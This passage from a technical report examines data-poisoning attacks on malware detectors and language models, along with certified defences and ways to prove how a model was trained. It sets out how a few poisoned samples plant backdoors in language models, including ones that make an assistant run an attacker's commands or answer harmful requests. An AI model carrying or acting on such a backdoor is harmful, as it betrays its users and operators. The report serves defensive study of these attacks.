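That is well above the five detections that EMBER2024 requires to label a file malicious, although EMBER2024 counts only products without known business ties. Waiting 30 days for the verdicts to settle might not help either, because the products would keep recognising the added item until someone made an exception.

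Lan and colleagues simulated the remaining steps so that they would not contaminate public data. Their dataset had about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious. They relabeled some harmless apps as "malicious", trained five detectors on about 32,000 of the apps, and repeated each test ten times. The table shows the average share of malware detected when false alarms were held to 0.1%.

| Detector | No poisoning | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
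|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees, Drebin features | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% | 71.8% |
| Linear model, Drebin features | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% | 23.4% |
| Neural network, Drebin features | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid features | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% | 40.8% |
| Random forest, MalScan features | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% | 56.2% |

Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan are published methods of describing an app. Drebin, for example, records the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, as do the boosted trees in the example detector.

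According to the paper's introduction, poisoning 1% of the training set can reduce performance by 15% when false alarms are rare. The detailed results for this dataset show smaller losses, from 1.3 to 11.6 percentage points. The smallest losses are hard to distinguish from chance, because the boosted trees' score typically varied by about seven points between runs at that level of poisoning. The example detector uses the same general method as the boosted trees, so poisoning 1% of its training data in this way would probably reduce its overall detection rate only slightly.

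The targeted attack was far more efficient. Lan and colleagues chose the TikTok app and added slightly altered versions of it to the training data, all labelled malicious. With false alarms held to 1%, five versions (about 0.015% of the training set) were enough to make four of the five detectors flag the real TikTok in every run. The fifth, the neural network, flagged it in 80% of runs. Malware detection otherwise hardly changed.

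A stricter alert threshold, set for a 0.1% false-alarm rate, gave some protection. The linear model never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 poisoned versions. The boosted trees did not flag it with five versions but flagged it in 80% of runs with 100. The two random forests still flagged it in at least 80% of runs with only five.

These figures come from one popular app. The researchers created the TikTok versions by editing the numbers that describe the app. They did not build working apps and have antivirus products label them. They therefore showed separately that antivirus products can be misled and that a few false labels can make a detector flag one app as malicious.

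The paper also tested a filter that compares each training file with its most similar neighbours and removes it if their labels differ. The next table shows the filter's effect on three detectors in another series of runs, with false alarms held to 0.1%. "Attack success" is the share of runs in which the detector flagged TikTok after training on 100 poisoned versions of it.

| Detector | Neighbours compared | Malware detected, no attack | Attack success |
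|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, Drebin | No filter | 88.2% | 80% |
| Boosted trees, Drebin | 3 | 85.3% | 30% |
| Boosted trees, Drebin | 11 | 72.6% | 0% |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | No filter | 58.9% | 100% |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 3 | 35.3% | 70% |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 11 | 12.1% | 0% |
| Random forest, MalScan | No filter | 66.8% | 100% |
| Random forest, MalScan | 3 | 18.5% | 0% |
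| Random forest, MalScan | 11 | 14.3% | 0% |

A vendor using the MalScan detector could stop the attack with this filter, but the detector would then miss more than four-fifths of all malware, even when not under attack. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the filter did not stop the attack on any of these three detectors. Lan and colleagues suggest that the filter fails because the poisoned versions resemble one another, so when it looks up the neighbours of one, it mostly finds others with the same false label.

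### Restricting sources, contributors and timing

Since filters are unreliable, a vendor may prefer to control where its data come from. The two attacks on malware detectors add files to different parts of the training set: the harmless files in Severi and colleagues' attack, and the malicious files in Lan and colleagues' attack.

A vendor could block the first route by taking harmless files only from sources that vet publishers. Android researchers often use Google's app store for this reason. But the vendor would then have few examples of old versions, specialist tools and in-house software. A detector trained on the restricted collection might raise more false alarms on these programs, although the two studies did not measure this.

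To block the second route, the vendor needs a better source of labels than a count of antivirus verdicts. Both studies note that there are far too many files for the vendor's own analysts to examine them all. As a less laborious check, Lan and colleagues suggest using developers' digital signatures, which become invalid when an app is altered. Antivirus companies could keep a list of the original signatures of legitimate apps, though it would protect only the developers on it. An altered copy of TikTok would not have the right signature, so a vendor could leave it out of training or send it to an analyst.

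Limiting how many files each account can submit makes large attacks harder. If the example detector's vendor accepted at most 100 files per account each week, an attacker who wanted 10,000 files in one week's training data would need 100 accounts. That may not be much of an obstacle, because the counterfeit OpenAI model described in the previous section received likes from 657 accounts whose names appeared to be automatically generated. An attack that needs only five files, like the one on TikTok, would fit within almost any limit. A limit would also exclude honest contributions from researchers and companies that submit malware in bulk.

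Delaying the use of new files gives people time to correct mistaken labels. The EMBER2024 detector stayed accurate through several weeks of drift, so a month's delay would probably reduce the example detector's accuracy only slightly on familiar malware, though it would reduce it more on new kinds. The delay does not protect against a clean-label backdoor, because the label is already correct.

If a vendor later discovers poisoned files, it can use its provenance records to find others from the same account. Vassilev and colleagues also describe "poison forensics", which traces a deployed model's mistake back to the training files that caused it, but the vendor must first recognise that the mistake was an attack. The next section covers training methods that limit how much a given number of poisoned files can change a prediction.

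### Backdoors in language models

Language-model assistants bring another open channel into the security operations centre. Developers first train the underlying model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get text into this collection.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models safer because they train on more text. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100,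 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

Every poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. The researchers tested for this using perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. They counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a clear success.

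With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. With 100 documents it did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

An earlier study assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the same model would be about 155,000 documents of this length.

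The planted behaviour was very narrow. A model that prints gibberish is temporarily useless, but it doesn't reveal secrets or dismiss a real alert. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They found a similar pattern when they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to make it switch from English to German. They also found it when they used fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training, to make models answer harmful requests. In the fine-tuning tests, the number of poisoned examples still mattered most when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

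The study does not show that 250 files could plant a backdoor in the example detector, because a malware detector learns from labelled feature values and uses a different algorithm from the one studied. Severi and colleagues varied the number of poisoned files in their Windows tests but kept the training set the same size, so their results can't show whether a larger training set would require more poisoned files.

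Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

Three papers from 2026 examine how well backdoors survive later training, and their results differ:

- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that made an assistant run an attacker's command. It survived later training on clean data, and the attack succeeded more often in larger models, up to 4 billion weights.
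- In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate by about half or more but did not remove it.
- *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a later stage of clean training, based on preferences between pairs of answers, deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

None of these papers repeats Souly and colleagues' central test. Hu and colleagues varied the poisoned share of a fixed amount of text, mostly using 0.1%, which is far more than 250 documents. Their work does show that pretraining backdoors can produce more than trivial behaviour such as gibberish. This matters most for assistants that can run commands. Banstola and colleagues' assistant has read-only tools, so a backdoor could distort its reports but could not use those tools to alter the operations centre's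 records.

### Laboratory results and real incidents

Most of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments. Severi and colleagues poisoned copies of public datasets. Lan and colleagues misled real antivirus products through VirusTotal but only simulated the effect on detectors. Souly and colleagues mostly poisoned models they had trained or downloaded. The early attacks on spam filters were also experiments, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the attackers in those studies had full knowledge of the training data and the model.

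Aryal and colleagues write that attackers could poison VirusTotal's data or mislead Gmail's spam filter with false reports, but they do not document a case of either. They also state that poisoning has compromised big companies. Their only cited example is Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot rather than a security tool, which picked up racist language from Twitter users in 2016.

Reports of attempted poisoning also do not prove that it worked. A burst of strange files on a submission service, or of false reports to a spam filter, shows only that somebody sent them. To prove that the attack succeeded, the vendor would have to find those files or reports in its training data and show that a model trained without them gives different verdicts.

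Successful poisoning attacks on security tools are probably rare. An attacker has to guess which features the vendor's model uses, prepare perhaps thousands of files, and wait without knowing whether the vendor will train on them. Some of the attacker's malware may also stop working once it contains the trigger. Evasion is usually simpler, because the attacker can change one piece of malware and immediately test it against a copy of the product. Criminals already get past detectors without poisoning them. For example, EMBER2024 includes 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product missed at first.

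This argument is weaker for targeted attacks like the one on TikTok, which need only a few files. The attacker also cannot use evasion instead, because the goal is to make the detector flag someone else's program, which the attacker cannot change on users' computers.

The lack of confirmed cases is also weaker evidence against some types of poisoning than against others. A vendor would probably notice an attack that ruined its detector's general accuracy. A working backdoor leaves that accuracy almost unchanged, and each piece of malware it lets through looks like an ordinary missed detection. The vendor is unlikely to discover the backdoor unless it investigates why the detector missed a particular file.

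## Provable limits on the effect of poisoned data

A vendor that cannot find the poisoned files in its training data can still limit the damage they do. A poisoning certificate is a proof that one prediction stays the same if an attacker poisoned at most a stated number of training files. The proof holds for any files an attacker might design, whereas most filters depend on a guess about what poisoned files look like.

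Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced the standard method in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They believed it was the first to prove limits on the effect of attackers who can add and remove training examples of any kind.

### Splitting the training data into groups

The method replaces one model with many. If the example detector's vendor used 1,000 groups, it would proceed as follows:

1. It treats each training file's hash as a whole number, divides it by 1,000 and uses the remainder as the file's group number.
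2. It trains a separate model on each group, which contains about 1,000 files.
3. When a new file arrives, all 1,000 models vote "malicious" or "benign", and the answer with more votes wins.

A file's group has to depend on that file alone. With hashes, adding or removing a file changes only one of the 1,000 groups. If the vendor instead filled the groups in order of arrival, one extra file near the start would push another file from the first group into the second, which would push one into the third, and so on through every group.

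Training also has to be repeatable, so that an unchanged group always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each group before training and fix the starting value of the random-number generator.

The models must not share anything calculated from the whole training set. Levine and Feizi found that an existing image-recognition program scaled its inputs using figures from all the training images, even when it trained on only a few of them, so they changed it to calculate those figures separately for each group. The example detector's vendor would have to calculate alert thresholds separately for each group too, because a threshold based on all million files would let one poisoned file affect every vote.

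### From votes to a certificate

Let n_A be the number of votes for the winning answer and n_B the number for the runner-up. An attacker adds or removes *r* files. Each of these files belongs to one group, so at most *r* models change. In the worst case, all *r* of them switch from the winner to the runner-up, which leaves the winner with n_A − r votes and the runner-up with n_B + r. The winner still wins if

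n_A − r > n_B + r

or, rearranged,

r < (n_A − n_B) / 2

The largest whole number that meets this condition is

r = ⌊(n_A − n_B − 1) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. This version counts a tie as a defeat for the winner. Levine and Feizi break ties in a fixed order, so their certificate can be larger by one for an answer that wins ties.

Suppose the example detector's models vote 620 to 380 that a file is malicious. The certificate covers ⌊(620 − 380 − 1) / 2⌋ = 119 added or removed files. With 119 changes the vote could fall to 501 to 499, and with 120 it could be tied. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 to 0 has a certificate of only 499, since no certificate can exceed half the number of groups.

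An attacker who knows the hash formula can choose which groups to poison, but this does not weaken the proof, which already assumes that every poisoned file is in a different group and changes that group's vote.

The vendor can calculate the certificate without knowing whether its data are already poisoned. If its training set gives a vote of 620 to 380, every training set that differs from it by at most 119 files gives the same answer. So if an attacker had added 100 of the files, the vendor would have got the same answer without them.

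The proof also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the trigger must not work without poisoning. Suppose models trained on clean data would vote 620 to 380 that a piece of ransomware containing the trigger is malicious. The attacker would then need at least 120 poisoned files to reverse the verdict. If the trigger already fools the clean models, the attack is evasion, and a poisoning certificate offers no protection against it.

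### Comparing the certificate with a known attack

Lan and colleagues' attack on TikTok worked against most detectors with only five poisoned files, about 0.015% of the training set. The same share of the example detector's training set is 150 files, more than the 119 the certificate covers. This doesn't show that the attack would succeed against the example detector.

The vote of 620 to 380 is invented, and a vote of 700 to 300 would have a certificate of 199 instead of 119. It is also unclear whether the attacker needs a certain share of the training data or a certain number of files. For Souly and colleagues' language models, the number mattered more than the share. If the same were true here, the attacker would need about five files, far fewer than 119.

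A certificate is also conservative, so an attack that exceeds its limit may still fail. If the attacker submitted 150 files with effectively random hashes, they would land in about 139 different groups, because some groups would receive more than one. About 62% of those groups' models, or 86, would have voted for the winner. If all 86 switched sides, the vote would be 534 to 466 and the verdict would stand. The attacker could do better by adjusting unused bytes in each file until its hash fell in a chosen group, but would also need to know how each group's model votes.

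### What the vendor has to count

Replacing a file can count as two changes, because it removes one file from its group and adds another, usually to a different group. A certificate of 119 therefore covers only 59 replacements. Changing a label can also count as two changes in Levine and Feizi's general formula, which allows the hash to depend on the label. The example detector's vendor hashes only the file's contents, so a relabelled file stays in its group and can change only one vote.

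If an antivirus company's mistake gives 5,000 files the wrong label, the vendor has to count 5,000 changes, even though they all came from one mistake. Antivirus companies also learn from submitted files, so an attacker's upload might change the labels of files the attacker never uploaded. Counting only the attacker's own uploads would then miss some changes and make the tool seem safer than it is.

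**A stable answer may be wrong.** If a new type of ransomware fools all 1,000 models, they vote unanimously that it is benign, and this wrong answer gets the largest possible certificate, 499. A program that called every file benign would get the same certificate for every file. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test items that the models classify correctly with a certificate of at least a given number of changes.

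The certificate is of little use unless the vendor restricts what it accepts, because anyone can send the submission service 120 files. Even with a limit of 100 files per account each week, a single account could exceed the certified 119 in its second week.

The vendor could instead put all the files from one account into the same group. The same proof would then apply to accounts rather than files, so 119 dishonest accounts could not change the result of a 620 to 380 vote, however many files each sent. But attackers can create accounts in bulk, and the groups would be very uneven in size, because some honest contributors send far more files than others.

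### Results and costs in 2020

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). In the table, "changes survived" is the number of added or removed images at which certified accuracy was 50%. The last column is the reported training time per model multiplied by the number of groups.

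| Images | Training set | Groups | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived | Training time on one graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
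| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | – | 5 hours |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

These figures are for an attacker who can choose a different set of changes for each test image. An attacker who had to fool the vote on many images with one set of changes would probably do less damage.

More groups allow larger certificates, but each model then learns from fewer examples. This tradeoff was worthwhile on MNIST. With 3,000 groups, each model trained on about 20 digits and was right only half the time, but the wrong votes were spread over nine other digits, so the correct digit usually still got the most votes. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 groups to 250 reduced both the accuracy and the certificates. With 1,000 groups, the vote was right on fewer than half the photographs, so certified accuracy could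 not reach 50% for any number of changes.

A malware detector chooses between only two answers, so wrong votes cannot spread across several answers, and a model that is right less than half the time pulls the vote towards the wrong one. Each of the example detector's 1,000 models would have to learn from about 1,000 files instead of a million. If each model had 500 trees, like the EMBER2024 detector, the customer's computer would also have to evaluate 500,000 trees for every file it scanned. Smaller models would reduce this computation but might be less accurate.

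Levine and Feizi's second method covers attackers who can change labels but not examples. Every model learns from all the examples without their labels, then from the labels in its own group. With 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, the models' vote was right on 89.02% of the photographs, and certified accuracy was still 50% at 392 changed labels. This is much better than the first method, but the proof assumes that all the examples are trustworthy. The method would therefore suit a vendor worried about an intruder who edits the label table, but not one worried about strangers who upload files.

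*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the original method by assigning each training example to several models in a fixed pattern. This gives each model more data, but one poisoned example can affect several models.

### How much poisoning any learner can withstand

The trade-off between the number of groups and their size may reflect a limit on every defence. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed that the limit depends on how much clean data the task requires. Suppose the best possible learning method needs at least *n* clean examples to judge a particular item accurately. The conjecture is that with a training set of *N* examples, no defence can tolerate more than about

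N / n

poisoned ones. "About" means up to a constant factor, which the conjecture does not specify.

If a learner needs a clean sample of *n* examples and *N*/*n* of the *N* available examples are poisoned, a random sample of *n* contains one poisoned example on average, so the learner cannot count on the sample being clean.

For the example detector, *N* is 1,000,000. If a common type of malware takes 1,000 examples to learn, the limit is on the order of 1,000 poisoned files. If an unusual type takes 100,000, the limit is on the order of 10. A detector may therefore be robust for some files and fragile for others.

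Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simplified tasks. In one, the learner can only memorise the answer for each of *m* unrelated inputs. It needs on the order of *m* random examples to have a good chance of seeing any particular input. A training set of *N* examples contains each input about *N/m* times, so an attacker can control the answer for one input by changing that many labels, or about 1/*m* of the set. The tolerable share of poisoned data is therefore inversely proportional to the required amount of clean data, as the conjecture predicts. Nobody has proved the conjecture for learning tasks in general.

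If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is close to the best possible defence, provided that it uses the most efficient learner. Let Δ be the winner's lead as a share of all votes. Apart from rounding, the certificate is then

Δ × N / (2n)

where *n* is now the number of examples in each group. In the example this is 0.24 × 1,000,000 / (2 × 1,000) = 120, which rounding and the rule about ties reduce to 119. The result is N/n multiplied by a constant, just like the conjectured limit.

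The vendor could get a larger certificate with a training method that achieved the same percentage lead with 500 files per group. It could then use 2,000 groups. The vote would be 1,240 to 760, and the formula would give a certificate of 239. Wang and colleagues tested this idea on images by training each model on automatically altered copies of its pictures, which lets it learn more from each one. At similar accuracy, the number of changes the method could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB.

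The conjecture implies that a larger training set can tolerate more poisoned examples. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues' near-constant number, because they tested ordinary training, while the conjecture is about the best possible defence.

### Measuring the robustness of a single model

Deep Partition Aggregation requires the vendor to replace its model with many weaker ones. A vendor could instead keep its usual model and calculate how much poisoning that model can withstand, but this is a hard mathematical problem even for simple models.

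*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that multiply each feature by a weight and compare the total with a threshold. It defines robustness as the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some such classifier fits all the labels and classifies one chosen item as the attacker wants. In one example, changing two labels among thousands was enough for a classifier to fit them all and read a particular handwritten 0 as a 4.

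Deciding whether this minimum number of label changes is below a given limit is NP-complete. A proposed set of changes is quick to check, but no known method finds the smallest set quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof uses a well-known hard problem, choosing the fewest junctions in a road network so that every road has a chosen junction at one or both ends. Gupta and colleagues turned each junction and each road into a training example, arranged so that changing the labels of a set of junctions gives the attacker the desired answer exactly when those junctions touch every road. A fast way to measure robustness would therefore also solve the road problem quickly.

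Useful estimates are still possible despite this result. Gupta and colleagues' program splits the training data into parts, finds the smallest number of label changes that succeeds on each part, and adds these numbers. The total cannot exceed the smallest number for the whole dataset, because any changes that succeed on the whole dataset must also succeed on each part. A separate procedure searches for a set of changes that works on the whole dataset, and the size of that set gives an upper limit.

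**Tracking every possible weight.** Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, developed a way to estimate the effect of poisoning on neural networks and other models that learn in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates how to change the weights to reduce the model's errors on a batch of examples:

new weights = old weights − α × average gradient

The gradient shows how the errors would change if each weight changed slightly, and α sets the size of the step.

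In its simplest form, Abstract Gradient Training stores a lower and an upper limit for each weight that together include every value the allowed poisoning could produce. At each training step, it updates these limits to account for any poisoned examples in the current batch and the effects of all earlier ones. If every combination of weights within the final limits gives the same verdict on a file, that verdict is certified.

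The method is sound, meaning that it never certifies a verdict that the allowed poisoning could change. It is also incomplete, meaning that it may fail to certify a safe verdict, because it limits each weight separately. For example, if two weights can each be anything from 0 to 1 but always add up to 1, separate limits also allow both to be 0 or both to be 1, and the method has to consider these impossible models. Such errors can accumulate over many steps until the limits are too wide to certify anything. More complicated descriptions can record how the weights depend on one another, but they take much longer to compute.

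The proof also assumes that poisoning does not affect the starting weights, the training settings or the order of the examples. Because the method follows gradient steps, the vendor could not apply it directly to the example detector's decision trees.

**Finding the exact worst case.** Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid these overestimates by describing the attack, the training and the final test as one optimisation problem. A variable sᵢ is 1 if the attacker changes training example *i* and 0 if not. An attacker who can change at most *n* examples must satisfy

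s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N ≤ n

Other equations describe every training step and the finished model's errors. A general-purpose solver then searches for the changes to the training data that do the most harm. Each solution it finds is a working attack, so the worst case is at least that bad. The solver also calculates an upper limit on the harm any attack can do. If the most harmful attack found reaches that limit, the worst case is known exactly.

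The researchers call this a proof of concept. Every model in the experiments had a single linear layer and learned from 80 to 320 examples, and each problem had a time limit of one hour. On an artificial dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove the exact worst case only for attacks that changed fewer than six labels. The number of ways to choose five labels rises from about 75 million in that dataset to about 8 × 10²⁷ in the example detector's million.

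When the solver ran out of time, its limit was still valid, though possibly too pessimistic. Earlier incomplete methods, including Abstract Gradient Training, could not guarantee accuracy above 0% in these experiments. The researchers attribute this to the use of smaller datasets than in earlier work.

### Certificates that use random samples and noise

Another approach also uses voting but randomizes the training data. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train each model on a random sample of the training set and add random noise to the features. They can also change some labels at random, and they add noise to the item being classified. The noise makes a slightly altered example look much like the original.

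To obtain a certificate, they calculate how far poisoning can shift the probabilities of the different random training sets. Let P be the distribution of these sets for clean data and Q the distribution for poisoned data. An f-divergence measures the difference between them:

D_f(Q‖P) = the average under P of f(Q/P)

Here Q/P is the ratio of the two probabilities for a given training set, and f is a convex (upward-curving) function that equals 0 when the ratio is 1. If poisoning changes nothing, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0.

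The simplest case is total variation, the largest amount *τ* by which the probability of any event can differ between P and Q. Poisoning can then reduce the winner's expected share of the votes by at most τ and increase the runner-up's by at most τ. The verdict is safe if

winner's share − runner-up's share > 2τ

This is the earlier argument about changed votes, with probabilities in place of counts.

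Suppose each of the example detector's models learns from 1,000 random draws from the training set, and an attacker has replaced 119 of the million files. The chance that a model's sample contains a poisoned file is

1 − (1 − 0.000119)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 11.2%

Even if every such model changed its vote, τ would be at most 11.2%, and 2τ at most 22.4%. That is less than the lead of 24 percentage points in a vote of 620 to 380, so the verdict would not change. But the vendor can train only a limited number of models, so it needs a slightly larger lead to allow for sampling error.

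Rose and Oprea's method lets a vendor combine limits on the number of changed examples, the size of each change, the labels and the trigger. In one test, models were trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s while an attacker slightly changed training images and added a small trigger to the test image. With 2% of the training images poisoned, certified accuracy was above 45%. An older method that adds noise to the whole training set, without sampling, gave no useful guarantee when more than 0.5% of the images were poisoned.

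Noise helps only if the attacker is limited to small changes. On MNIST, the certificates were much larger when the attacker could move each image by a distance of at most 1, by Rose and Oprea's measure, than when the attacker could change images without limit. At a distance of 2, the difference almost disappeared. Anyone can upload any file to a submission service, so the example detector's vendor would gain little from the noise. The proof also assumes that the attacker can only alter existing examples, but an open service lets attackers add new ones.

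The certificates also take a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and accepted a 0.1% chance that sampling error would make a certificate invalid.

### Malware data and commercial scale

Deep Partition Aggregation has been tested on malware detectors at least once. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a poisoning attack that exploits disagreements between antivirus products and the detectors that learn from their labels. When 13 antivirus products supplied the labels and the detectors had no defence, the attack succeeded against 92.08% of the chosen files on average. The researchers then tried several defences, including Deep Partition Aggregation with five groups, but for most combinations of detector and defence, the attack succeeded almost as often as it did without a defence.

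This result doesn't contradict Levine and Feizi's proof. With five groups, even a unanimous vote is certified against at most two poisoned files, so the proof doesn't cover larger attacks. The trial measured how often one attack succeeded, not how many poisoned files each verdict could withstand.

Levine and Feizi, Wang and colleagues, and Rose and Oprea measured their certificates on images, with no more than 60,000 training examples. The example detector has a million, and commercial vendors need far more. A larger training set might allow larger certificates, since the vendor could use more groups without making them smaller. But we can't infer from the image results how many files a malware model needs in each group, or how large a lead the correct verdict would usually have.

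## Proving how a model was trained and examining the finished model

A poisoning certificate holds only if the vendor trained its models as it describes, and a signature on the finished weights is not evidence that it did. A buyer may therefore want to know whether the stated data produced these weights. The buyer may also want to know whether the model contains a backdoor, which is possible even if the vendor described its training truthfully.

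For the example detector, an auditor could answer the first question by repeating the training. The vendor would hand over the labels, features, training program and settings, and the auditor would rebuild the 500 trees and compare hashes. The vendor must be willing to disclose its data, and the auditor needs an exact copy of the vendor's software, since small differences can change the result, as Liu and Tsai found with compressed models. For a large language model, repeating the whole training costs far too much. Researchers have developed three alternatives.

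### Replaying parts of the training

Proof-of-learning, a method from Jia and colleagues, lets an auditor check samples of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which considers how to enforce rules on large training runs, describes the procedure:

1. During training, the vendor regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.
2. It also records the settings and the order in which the program used the data.
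3. The auditor chooses some segments of the record, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
4. The auditor loads the first checkpoint of each segment, trains on the recorded data, and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

The vendor has to commit to the training record before it learns which segments the auditor will choose. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) uses a hash tree, like the one in Sigstore's log, so that the vendor can reveal one segment and prove that it belongs to the original record. Checkpoints take up a lot of space, so *SciCheck* (2026) publishes one hash for each pass through the data and keeps only the segments drawn for checking.

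Suppose the vendor forged a fraction *f* of the segments and the auditor checks *k* of them at random. If a replay always exposes a forgery, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Spot checks, like the random sample of labels described earlier, find widespread faults more reliably than rare ones. If the vendor forged 100 of 1,000 segments, checking 20 at random gives an 88% chance of including at least one forged segment. If the vendor forged only one, the chance is 2%.

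Replays don't always expose forgeries either. Different processors round numbers differently, so an honest replay may not match the checkpoint exactly, and the auditor has to accept small differences. *SciCheck* cites two studies in which attackers constructed records that passed the check and took fewer resources than honest training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) mentions a proposal to check the segments in which the weights changed most. A forger who knew that rule could hide a false step in a segment with smaller changes. The paper also notes that no method yet had a formal security guarantee.

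The same paper notes that a developer could train on undisclosed data before starting the record, so the auditor must also check that the record begins with untrained weights.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure that convinces an auditor which data produced a model. One of the two checks it adds requires the trainer to commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the "random" choices in training. Otherwise, a dishonest trainer could try many seeds and keep the one that suited it.

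The second check relies on models temporarily overfitting to examples they have just seen. If a checkpoint does unusually well on an example, the trainer probably used that example shortly before. In experiments, these procedures caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time, but the results don't rule out new attacks that could evade them.

Replay uses ordinary training steps, so it has no built-in limit on model size. Choi and colleagues say their methods are compatible with most current ways of training large models. Replay mainly requires storage for the checkpoints and computation to repeat the chosen segments, and the auditor needs access to the data and weights for those segments.

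### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A vendor could use one to prove that a stated algorithm, run on a fixed dataset, produced certain weights. The vendor first publishes commitments, which are short values that fix the data and weights without disclosing them. Its software then translates every calculation in the training into equations and computes a proof that they all hold. An auditor can check this proof quickly without repeating the training. The vendor has only a negligible chance of proving a false statement, as long as certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve.

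Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that early practical systems mostly handled simple models such as logistic regression. A later system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 104 days.

Proving only the last stage of training takes less computation than proving all of it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers a common form of fine-tuning that leaves a language model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Proving each step took 16.8 seconds with the smaller of two sets and 31.2 seconds with the larger, or about 47 and 87 hours for 10,000 steps. The final proof was 4.1 MB, and a laptop checked it in under a fifth of a second. The proof covers only the fine-tuning, so a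 backdoor already in the original weights would remain.

Liang and colleagues reached 13 billion weights by proving a weaker statement. Their system proves how a finished model scores on a test, and the order of events prevents cheating:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
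4. The trainer proves the score that the committed weights achieve on them.

The trainer cannot adapt the model to the test, because it has to fix the weights before the test. Proofs took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for the largest model, and checking took less than half a second. These times come from separate measurements of the main calculations, using 512-token texts and weights rounded to whole numbers.

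The method does not establish which data or algorithm produced the weights, even though the paper's title includes the words "proof of training". It would also miss a backdoor unless the auditor's test happened to contain the trigger.

A proof that does cover the training data can help an auditor investigate later. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the provider commits to its data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then ask further questions about the data and weights. If analysts found that malware with a certain string was evading the example detector, an auditor could find out how many training files contained that string without seeing the files.

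### Attestation by protected hardware

Attestation is a signed statement that a stated program ran or a stated step took place. When a processor does the signing, the auditor trusts the chip and its manufacturer instead of checking the calculations. In a typical design, the steps are:

1. The manufacturer builds a private key into the processor and vouches for the matching public key.
2. The vendor loads its training program into a protected part of the machine's memory. The processor encrypts this memory and keeps other software, including the operating system, from reading or changing it.
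3. The processor records the program's hash.
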